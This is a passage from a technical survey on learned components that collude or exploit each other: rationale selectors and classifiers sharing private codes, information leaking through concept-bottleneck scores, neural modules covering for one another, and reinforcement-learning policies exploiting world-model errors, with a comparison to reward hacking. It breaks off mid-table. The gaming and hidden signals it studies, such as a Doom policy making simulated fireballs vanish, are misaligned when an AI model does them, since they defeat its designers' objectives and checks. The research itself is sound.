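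Chang and colleagues used opposing selectors. For the negative class, one selector picks words from negative reviews and another picks words from positive reviews. Both are trained to make their selections look as if they came from negative reviews, and a third network is trained to tell them apart. Picking commas does not help the first selector, because its opponent can pick them from positive reviews too. But if "gross" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones, the opponent can pick it in at most 2% of its reviews, so the word remains a reliable sign of a negative review.

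Their argument that this prevents degeneration assumes that a text is an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class, so it does not cover codes based on position or combinations of words, although an opponent might learn to copy those as well.

The results in practice were mixed. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared published F1 scores, which combine both the share of selected words that human annotators had marked and the share of marked words that the selector found. With opposing selectors, F1 rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 for palate, but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma.

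### Remedies that change the connection

The selector and classifier usually have separate encoders, which turn words into internal representations. Folded Rationalization (FR) makes them share one. The shared encoder also has to process full reviews, where a comma doesn't predict the rating, and this should make it harder for the classifier to treat a comma as evidence.

Liu and colleagues offered a proof that FR's classifier gives the same output for every uninformative selection at the best possible accuracy. They acknowledged that the proof assumes a perfect fit to the data. One step also infers that two selections are the same because they lead to the same prediction, which does not follow in general.

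Their experiments are more convincing. They deliberately planted a code by first training the selector to include a review's first word for one class and leave it out for the other. They then trained the selector and classifier together on ratings of palate. The first column shows how accurately the selector signalled the label before joint training:

| Planted code | Standard pair, accuracy | Standard pair, F1 | FR, accuracy | FR, F1 |
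|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62–63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 66–67% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| About 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 75–76% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

Without a planted code, the standard pair had an accuracy of 90.0% and an F1 of 65.5. The strongest code lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 points, but its selections then barely resembled the human ones. This shows that joint training can preserve a code once it exists, but not how often one arises without being planted. The code affected FR much less, though its F1 still fell from 67.0 to 51.0.

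In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) instead disrupted the signal during training by replacing some of the selected words with random ones before the classifier received them. They most often replaced words that are common across all texts, which made a code made of punctuation unreliable. Dropout makes hidden units unreliable in a similar way.

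They tested this on film reviews because the beer-review website had asked for its data to be withdrawn. Their selector used BERT, a pre-trained language model. These are averages over five runs:

| Selector | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | F1 without noise | F1 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT frozen | 85.0% | 85.8% | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| BERT trained further | 82.4% | 87.9% | 27.6 | 33.3 |

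Without noise, the more adaptable selector did worse on both measures, as expected if adaptability makes codes easier to form. However, its accuracy varied widely between runs. With noise, it did better than the frozen selector.

Noise also has drawbacks. On a fact-checking task, it raised F1 from 36.7 to 39.5 but lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 78.2%. The selector also sometimes left out common words that belonged in the explanation, such as "film". And because the program replaces distinctive words less often, it would be less likely to disrupt a code built from them than one built from punctuation.

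### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argued that the selector can create misleading correlations even when the data contain none. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains a full stop, so full stops are unrelated to the label. If an untrained selector happens to pick the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, 75% of the selected full stops come from positive reviews. The classifier then learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking more of them in positive reviews.

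To test how readily a classifier learns such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words, with no reward for accuracy. A classifier trained on these arbitrary selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the accuracy of one trained on full texts. The full-text classifier was about 58% accurate on the same selections, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the selections contained little real evidence about the rating.

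The 58% may understate that evidence, because the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%, but for appearance rather than aroma.

The classifier trained on arbitrary selections also did poorly on new reviews. A working code would also work on new reviews, because the selector would keep using it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that classifiers can fit accidental patterns in a selection than that those patterns become a stable code.

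Liu and colleagues also attacked trained pairs by training another network, the attacker, to pick words from a review that would make the classifier predict the opposite label. The attacker can fool a classifier that treats a full stop as positive by picking one from a negative review, but it cannot fool a classifier that relies on praise if the review contains none. The attacks often succeeded against standard pairs, which suggests that their classifiers relied on meaningless patterns. But some reviews contain both praise and criticism, so a successful attack does not prove that the selector and classifier shared a code.

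Their remedy trains the classifier to give every class the same probability when it receives the attacker's selection. The classifier can still learn from real evidence. Suppose a phrase of praise occurs at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. Even if the attacker picks it from every negative review that contains it, the classifier's target for the phrase is 1 in the positive reviews and 0.5 in the negative ones. The average target is at least 0.75, so the classifier still treats the phrase as positive.

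With about 10% of the words selected, the remedy raised F1 on beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8 for the standard pair and from 50.8 to 57.7 for FR. The gain for FR suggests that sharing an encoder had not fully solved the problem, though the extra training may have helped in some other way. Each text result comes from a single random seed.

The beer results for appearance also barely test the selector on negative reviews, because the annotated set has 923 positive reviews and only 13 negative ones. A selector that picked sensible phrases from positive reviews and a comma from every negative one would still score well. The hotel reviews that Liu and colleagues used are split nearly evenly between the two classes. On those, the remedy raised the standard pair's F1 by 4.6 to 13.6 points, but FR's by only 0.2 to 2.9.

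## Concept bottlenecks and module networks whose parts have named jobs

The selector and classifier in selective rationalisation can form a private code because their loss includes no check on what the selected words mean. Concept bottleneck models include such a check. In a model that identifies birds, a concept predictor scores each photograph for human-readable concepts, such as "black wings", and a label predictor predicts the species from those scores alone. The concept predictor can have its own loss because people have labelled the concepts in the training photographs. Neural module networks also give each component a named job, but engineers often train them only on the final answer. In both designs, components can do something other than their named jobs while the system stays accurate.

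### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two components:

- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and the label predictor to the true concepts. The two components meet only afterwards.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to its scores.
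- Joint training adjusts both components at once to minimise the task loss + λ × the concept loss.

When λ is close to zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match any concept, and as λ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

The concept loss can remove the freedom that joint training otherwise leaves. In the chain with factors u and v, let u be the concept predictor, with a correct value of 1. The joint loss becomes

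½(uv − 1)² + ½λ(u − 1)²

For any positive λ, this is zero only when u = 1 and v = 1. But in this example, the task needs only the correct concept. If the concept list omits information the task needs, joint training can lower the task loss by making the scores carry it.

Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. For the knees, the table gives root mean square errors, with severity on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, it gives the percentage of wrong answers:

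| Training | Knee severity | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On the birds, joint training closed most of the gap to the ordinary network and had the lowest concept error of the three. These figures show no drawback to joint training, but the concept error for birds measures only whether each score falls on the correct side of a threshold, so the exact value could also carry other information.

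### How a correct score can carry extra information

Suppose the task is to tell two bird species apart by their beaks, one straight and one hooked, but the only concept is "black wings". Half the birds of each species have black wings. The concept predictor could give black-winged birds a score of 0.99 if the beak is straight and 0.9 if it is hooked, and give the other birds 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor can still identify the species, because the scores for straight-beaked birds are closer to 0 or 1.

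Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the predictor's representation of it, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, I(C; Y) is zero because wing colour is unrelated to species. I(Ĉ; Y) is one bit, which is enough to decide between two equally likely species.

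If both losses are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, a code that lowers half the confident scores from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the average concept loss by only about 0.05. It can lower the task loss by up to 0.69, because without it the label predictor could only guess. Joint training therefore favours the code for any λ below about 14. A higher λ does not rule out leakage, since a code that uses 0.999 and 0.99 raises the concept loss by only about a tenth as much.

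*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) measures leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the score Ĉ adds about the label Y once the true concept C is known. This measure also detects leakage when the predictor makes many concept errors. Such errors can lower I(Ĉ; Y) by as much as the leaked information raises it, in which case the first definition shows no leakage.

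In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced leakage by leaving out a concept that the label depended on. They generated three independent numbers for each example, and the label was 1 if at least two of them were positive. They gave the model only two concepts, whether the first number was positive and whether the second was.

These two concepts determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the label depends on the third number, so a model given only the true concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90%.

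The two scores contained information about the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Each score predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, but also predicted the missing concept, whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third, unlabelled score did not reliably isolate the missing concept in that score. Some leakage remained even when the list of concepts was complete, and each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67.

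### Telling odd from even without a relevant concept

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In their best-known demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues trained the components sequentially, so the concept predictor received no signal from the task. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits.

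The correct value of both concepts was now "no" for every image, so the true concepts contained no information about the label (I(C; Y) = 0), and a label predictor using them could only guess. The label predictor was right 69% of the time when it used the concept predictor's scores. With two equally common labels, that accuracy requires the scores to contain at least 0.1 bits of information about the label.

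The concept predictor was trained without any 4s, so its score could not measure how much an image resembled one. It had learned only to give every image a low score, but some scores were lower than others. Mahinpei and colleagues explained that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and so preserves some information about how the images are arranged. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. A classifier that used only that position could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

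In this demonstration, the label predictor adapted to accidental differences in the scores, but the concept predictor never adapted to the label predictor. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, by Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), recommends sequential training to reduce leakage. Sequential training removes the training pressure on the concept predictor to encode the label, but it doesn't remove information that the scores contain by accident.

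Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes those accidental differences. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a similar test without 3s and 4s. Accuracy was 67.3% with the original scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

However, rounding also discards genuine uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the concept was impossible to determine for one class and easy for the other, so uncertainty about the concept was evidence about the label. Accuracy was 51.9% with rounded scores. It rose to 95.2% when they ran the concept predictor many times with dropout switched on, rounded each result and averaged them. On the digits, this method stayed at chance. They treat uncertainty about the concept as legitimate evidence, but it fits the formal definition of leakage because the true concept does not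 contain it.

Binary concepts can also be informative without being meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and recording which side each image fell on. Using the true binary values to classify four digits as odd or even gave 78.3% accuracy, and using the predicted scores gave 92.4%. A bottleneck's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

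### Correcting a concept

One reason to build a concept bottleneck is that a user can correct its concept predictions. If a radiologist finds no bone spur where the model scored one, she can change that score and the label predictor will recompute the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true concept values. On the knee x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model had the lowest error, as one would expect, because its label predictor had trained on true concepts.

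In a jointly trained model with λ = 0.01, however, replacing the scores with the true concepts slightly increased the error, because the label predictor had adapted to the old scores. Correcting u alone had the same effect in the chain. In the beak example, a user who raises a score from 0.9 to 1 to confirm that a bird's wings are black also removes the indication that its beak is hooked, which may turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

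High concept accuracy does not guarantee that corrections will help. When Koh and colleagues made the knee model's label predictor linear, corrections helped less, even though the concept scores were just as accurate, and they could not explain why. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that measures of leakage strongly predict how a model responds to corrections.

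Ragkousis and Parbhoo object to leakage because it makes corrections unreliable and because explanations based on the concepts may mislead if the prediction relied on something else. Their method confines leakage to places where users can inspect it. They first train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on the true binary concepts. If those questions don't settle the label, the method may add questions about the exact scores, such as whether a concept's score exceeds some value. The added branches show which examples depend on leakage, and the reduction in uncertainty at each branch estimates how much. But a user would still not know what the difference between two scores represents.

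### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage would make most concept models impractical. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. If the label depends on something missing from the list, a model without leakage cannot be accurate. He therefore proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it.

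His notion of benign leakage divides each concept's representation into a part that the user overwrites when correcting the concept, and a residual part R that the correction leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- R contains nearly all the information about the label that the true concepts lack, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the input.
- The information about a concept that helps to predict the label is in the part that the user overwrites.

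The code in the beak example fails the first condition because a single number carries both the concept and the leaked information, and a correction replaces the whole number.

To encourage benign leakage, he trains with an added loss term, the task loss computed with every listed concept set to its true value. This term trains the label predictor to work with corrected concepts, as independent training does, but also lets it use the residual information.

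He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, a hybrid, added 500 unlabelled numbers to the 22 concept scores in its bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had warned that a bypass like this might also carry information about the listed concepts, which would prevent a user from cleanly correcting them. Corrections barely affected the hybrid without the new term, but raised its accuracy when the term was included. Before any corrections, the hybrid with the term was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra numbers. Its concept scores were about as good (an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.939).

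He also compared the five bottleneck values that each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's top five matched the independent model's. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that the hybrid uses the listed concepts in much the same way as a model that most researchers would call interpretable.

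These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but they are less convincing about interpretation. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with every listed concept correct, so it must have used information that the list did not contain. Comparing the top weights does not measure the combined effect of the other 500 numbers, which can be large even if each weight is small.

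Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, no concept model can fully explain its predictions. The listed concepts indeed can't fully explain the label, which also depends on things outside the list. But if a model uses only binary concepts, a user can work out its prediction from those concepts alone, even when the prediction is wrong, which isn't possible with the hybrid. The better model depends on whether the user needs to reconstruct the decision or mainly wants an accurate system that accepts corrections.

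The second condition also lacks a direct test. His proof that the new term maximises the residual information assumes that corrections already change only the concept part. He suggests that training will bring this about because networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. In support, he trained a network with no concept loss but overwrote 22 of its units with the true concepts as part of the new term. The units came to predict those concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This is good evidence that the new term encourages the separation, but it doesn't show that the term guarantees it.

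The new term also did not help every design. On animal photographs, when only 9 of the 85 concepts were used, jointly trained models with a single score per concept were more accurate than the independent model before any corrections, but they lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

He sets aside the concern that leaked information may include shortcuts, patterns such as a typical background that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. He regards this as a problem for neural networks in general, but it matters for concept models in particular because one hope was that they would rely less on shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues gave each bird species a typical background in training and then switched the backgrounds, the ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong and the jointly trained bottleneck 48.2%. A bypass with 500 unlabelled numbers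 could let the model use the background again. His corrections also came from the data sets' labels, so the experiments do not show whether people would find such a model easier to understand or correct.

### Modules that do each other's work

Neural module networks divide a task into steps. To count the black dogs in a picture, the network runs the program

count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

in which each step is a trained module. The "find" module should select every dog, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should count them. If "find" selects only the black dogs and "filter" keeps everything it receives, the count is still right. Both modules are wrong by their reference functions, and each error offsets the other. The same "find" module would fail in a program that counts all the dogs.

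Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how well modules did their named jobs. Their first test used NLVR2, a data set in which the network must decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. They supplied the correct program for each sentence, so any errors came from the modules.

An object detector proposed boxes around objects in the photographs, and each module gave every box a probability of belonging to its output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A box was selected if its probability was above 0.5, and a selected box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with an expert's box. Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 scores as in the tests of text selectors, but for boxes instead of words. The detector missed some objects, so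 the highest possible score was 0.89.

| Network | Correct answers | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that handles overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with words isolated | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with modules trained first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate network had the least faithful modules. Its "count" module had access to the visual features of the boxes, so it could find and filter objects itself. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but "count" still gave the correct answer, three.

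The other counters could not compensate in this way because they had no access to the visual features. One added up the probabilities it received. The other, with fewer than 300 parameters, also learned to ignore low probabilities and to avoid counting overlapping boxes twice. But even with the simplest counter, different sets of probabilities can produce the same count. If there are three dogs, probabilities of 0.5 on six boxes add up to three, just as probabilities of 1 on the three dogs do.

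Isolating the words removed another way for one module to do another's job. The network normally represents each word in the context of the whole sentence, so its representation of "llamas" in a sentence about llamas eating can also include information about eating. In one example, "find" selected none of the llamas in a picture, apparently because it was selecting only llamas that were eating. When Subramanian and colleagues hid the other words from the module, it selected the llamas correctly. For the last change, they trained "find" and "filter" on another data set with labelled boxes before training the whole network.

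With both changes, the module score rose from 0.11 to 0.47 and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Some of the remaining shortfall came from ordinary recognition errors. The best network scored 0.71 for finding dogs but only 0.05 for finding safety pins. A low score therefore shows that a module is not doing its job, but it does not show that another module is compensating for it.

The second test used DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about numbers and dates in a passage. Each module spreads probability over the words of the passage, and the module error is the sum of −log(probability on the phrase) over the phrases people marked as correct. Lower is better, but the minimum isn't zero when several phrases are correct. A perfect module that splits its probability evenly between four phrases has an error of 4 ln 4, or about 5.5, so the error is more useful for comparing networks than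 for judging one alone.

When Subramanian and colleagues supplied programs for some of the training questions, the module error was 11.2 and the answers scored 65.3. Adding automatically generated targets for the modules that find numbers and dates lowered the module error to 6.5 and raised the answer score slightly, to 65.7. The modules for finding and filtering phrases also improved, although they had no targets of their own. Training one module to do its intended job can therefore make it harder for neighbouring modules to depart from theirs.

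The choice of modules also mattered. Without modules for sorting and comparing, "find" has to select only the longest touchdown, when it should select all touchdowns. Subramanian and colleagues describe the error of 8.4 in a network without those modules as a significant deterioration, presumably from 6.5. In networks trained without any programs, removing a module that could answer directly from the passage lowered the module error from 9.5 to 6.9, but also the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

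More faithful modules did not always improve performance on new combinations of steps. In three tests on the photographs, with longer programs or new combinations of modules, the least faithful network tended to do best. On the passages, networks trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" were tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. That supervision also gave the network additional training in finding numbers, so better separation between the modules may not account for the whole improvement.

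## Policies that exploit the errors of a learned model

One component can learn to depend on another's errors even if the two have separate losses, as Mahinpei and colleagues' label predictor did with a frozen concept predictor. The same one-sided dependence can arise in reinforcement learning, where a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take. The component that adapts is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment. Training adjusts the policy to raise its return, the total reward over an episode.

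Real trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Engineers therefore often train another network on recorded data to predict how the environment responds to actions. This network is a learned model of the environment, or world model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that such models can also run faster than many conventional simulators. The policy then trains inside the model:

1. The policy chooses an action in the current state.
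2. The model predicts the next state and the reward.
3. These two steps repeat, producing an imagined episode called a rollout.
4. Training adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return.

The model is meant to reproduce the behaviour of the real environment, and its loss measures how well it predicts the recorded data. The policy's loss depends only on the predicted return, which may be high because the policy is good or because the model is wrong. Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the model because of the model's errors and does worse in the real environment.

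### Why training finds the errors

Searching for the highest predicted return favours policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose every available policy would earn 50, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of ten estimates will be about 65 on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 82. The chosen policy will still earn only 50, so the overestimate grows with the number of policies compared.

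The errors of real models depend on one another and are unevenly spread. They tend to be largest in states that were rare in the training data, and a policy's actions can lead to such states. Training the policy can therefore cause a distribution shift for the model. Underrating good actions also does harm, because training then abandons them.

### Monsters that never fire

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration using a level of the video game Doom. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

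Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict a probability distribution for the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die. The policy had 1,088 parameters, compared with about 6 million in the two networks. They trained the policy entirely inside the learned model, then tested it in the real game.

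In early experiments, training produced a policy that moved so that the simulated monsters never fired during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it disappear, which was impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that the policy received the model's internal state as an input, which they compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for training to find actions that manipulated the simulation.

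Their remedy was to make the model more random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less likely outcomes from its predicted distribution. They trained policies at five temperatures and measured each one's average score over 100 episodes of the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
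| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the policy trained at a temperature of 0.1 was slightly worse than random play, despite a nearly perfect score in the model. The policy trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the model and passed the 750 steps required to solve the task. Randomness makes it harder for a policy to rely on a precise sequence of wrong predictions, but too much makes the simulated game too hard to learn from.

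The result at 0.1 has a different cause from the disappearing fireballs. With almost no randomness, the model never switched to the outcomes in which monsters shoot, whatever the player did, so the policy could survive without manipulating the model.

The score in the learned model was highest at the temperature where the score in the real game was lowest, so choosing the temperature required tests in the real game.

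The problem persists in recent robotics research. *WoVR* (2026) gives an example in which a world model predicts that a robot will grasp an object, but the same actions fail in reality. Training on such a prediction would reward the policy for a grasp that doesn't work.

### Models that rank policies oppositely

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a model can avoid this problem altogether. It defines exploitation by the order in which two models rank policies. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π if the environment behaves according to model T. Two models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

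J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real environment and T′ is the learned model, then π is really better but looks worse in the model.

A simplified version of an example in the paper shows how small the model's error can be. A machine earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. At each step, the policy must press one of two buttons. In reality, button A is safe, and each press of button B breaks the machine with probability 0.01. The learned model swaps the effects of the two buttons.

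The paper discounts later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, and these are the expected returns:

| Policy | In reality | In the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Always press A | 10 | 9.17 |
| Always press B | 9.17 | 10 |

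Every probability in the model is within 0.01 of its true value, yet the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Choosing the policy it ranks first reduces the return by about 8%. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 and the returns are 100 and about 50, so the same error reduces the return by about half.

Under this definition, which differs from the usual idea of model exploitation, a model is exploitable only if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. A model that overestimated every policy's return by 100 would not be exploitable, because it would still identify the best policy despite its false predictions. But an unexploitable model is not necessarily good. A model that gave every policy the same return would also be unexploitable. Ha and Schmidhuber's model came close to this at a temperature of 0.1, and it was useless for training.

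The paper calls a model trivial if it gives all policies the same return, and calls two models equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Non-stationary policies are those whose choices can depend on the time step as well as the state. The paper first shows that if all such policies are available, any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable.

The result rules out a milder disagreement, in which one model has a tie where the other does not. Suppose the first model gives policies A and B a return of 5 each, while the second gives A 7 and B 5. The first model is not trivial, so it must rank some policy C above another policy D, say at 6 and 4. Now mix the policies by tossing a weighted coin before each episode:

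- Mixture 1 follows A in 90% of episodes and D in 10%.
- Mixture 2 follows B in 90% of episodes and C in 10%.

The first model gives mixture 1 an expected return of 4.9 and mixture 2 an expected return of 5.1, so it ranks mixture 2 higher. If all returns lie between 0 and 10, the second model gives mixture 1 at least 6.3 and mixture 2 at most 5.5, which reverses the ranking. Non-stationary policies can achieve the same expected returns as these mixtures, so the result also applies to them.

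Policies that depend only on the state need a different argument, because mixing their actions in each state does not simply average their returns. The paper relies on the return changing smoothly with the action probabilities. If a small change to a policy raises its return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in a region of policies, the two models must rank all policies in the same order.

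The result therefore holds for any set that contains some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities, such as the set of all policies that depend only on the state. It also holds if only nearly optimal policies are allowed, or only policies that choose one action in each state with high probability.

### The difference from reward hacking

In reward hacking, training raises the return under a reward function that fails to capture what the designers wanted. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a change of policy that raises the return under one reward function but lowers it under another. Exploitation of a learned model can be defined the same way, with the learned model and the true environment in place of the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues also proved that such reversals are unavoidable on large sets of policies. Their proof does not carry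 over to models, because the return is a linear function of the rewards but not of the transition probabilities.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any exploitable pair of models can be turned into a hackable pair of reward functions, but that the reverse is not always possible. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for pressing A and the other gives 1 for pressing B, whatever the state. The two functions rank the policies "always press A" and "always press B" in opposite orders. But under either function, each policy's return depends only on which button it presses, so every model of the environment ranks the two policies the same way.

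The two phenomena also differ when only finitely many policies are available. In that case, under mild conditions, there is always a pair of reward functions that avoids reversals without being trivial or equivalent. The paper shows that there is no such guarantee for models, and concludes that exploitation persists in finite sets of policies.

Its counterexample does not support that conclusion. It has three policies: one earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one does so only in one of two states. Every model ranks them in the same order, so no pair of models has the required property. But no model can rank them wrongly either, so exploitation is impossible in this example. Whether it can be avoided in other finite sets depends on the task, and the paper leaves the general conditions open.

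### How far ahead is safe

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a weaker property. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies oppositely, and each model gives its higher-ranked policy an advantage of more than ε. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions for any state and action. This is the greatest difference in the probability that they give to any set of next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the models cannot be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

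H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

For the machine, δ is 0.01. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to ε = 1, the safe horizon is ½(2 + √400) = 11. An effective horizon of 10 is therefore safe, which agrees with the difference of 0.83 in the table. An effective horizon of 100 is far beyond the limit. The simpler condition that the horizon be shorter than √(ε/δ) gives a limit of 10.

The formula is hard to apply because δ is the model's largest error over all states and actions, including those that never occurred in the training data. If the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome for even one state and action, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε.

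### What the theorems do not show

The theorems show that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the reversal will greatly reduce the real return. The pair could consist of two poor policies that training soon discards. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not remove reversals, but it limits the loss in real return. If all the policies are within 0.01 of the best real return, choosing the wrong one reduces the return by at most 0.01.

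The paper's examples show that reversals can be much smaller than the guarantee allows. With a maximum return of 10, two models had a δ of 0.81, so the guarantee allowed a reversal of up to 8.79, but the largest was 0.66. In another pair, with a δ of 0.14, the models ranked all the policies considered in the same order, although the guarantee allowed a reversal of 5.58. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover most descriptions of a robot's movements.

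### Shorter rollouts

The safe horizon is a reason to plan over fewer steps. Prediction errors also build up within a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes this problem in video models used to train robot policies.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) takes a few action sequences from a trained policy and improves them using a learned model. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the resulting state. Plans usually covered three steps. Longer plans did not always help and made performance worse on some tasks, possibly because the model was inaccurate over more steps than it had been trained on.

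Very short plans also have a drawback, because they ignore later rewards. An earlier method that planned only one step ahead scored 591 on a simulated running task, compared with 836 for a version of Dream-MPC that planned 15 steps ahead. The methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of plan length.

Many planners make up for a short rollout by adding a learned estimate of the return after its last step. Keeping the rollout within the safe horizon then does not protect them, because later rewards still affect the plan through this estimate. The estimate can also be wrong, so the planner can exploit its errors as well as the model's.

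### Avoiding uncertain predictions

Another defence is to avoid the parts of the model that are likely to be wrong. Engineers often train an ensemble of models and treat disagreement between its members as a sign of error. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three cautious methods. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted return where the ensemble members disagree. MOReL stops a rollout when the disagreement exceeds a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated return of actions unlike those in the data, without measuring uncertainty.

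*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for using a model only where uncertainty is low. The model's worst error in the region where the policy uses it limits how much the model can overestimate the return, so large errors elsewhere do no harm. The argument assumes that uncertainty indicates error, but an ensemble will miss an error that all its members share.

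Spieler and Behnke tested a related penalty on two existing planners, TD-MPC2 and BMPC. It measured disagreement between several estimates of the return, not between models of the environment. These are average scores on three sets of eight tasks, with success rates for Meta-World and returns for the other two:

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
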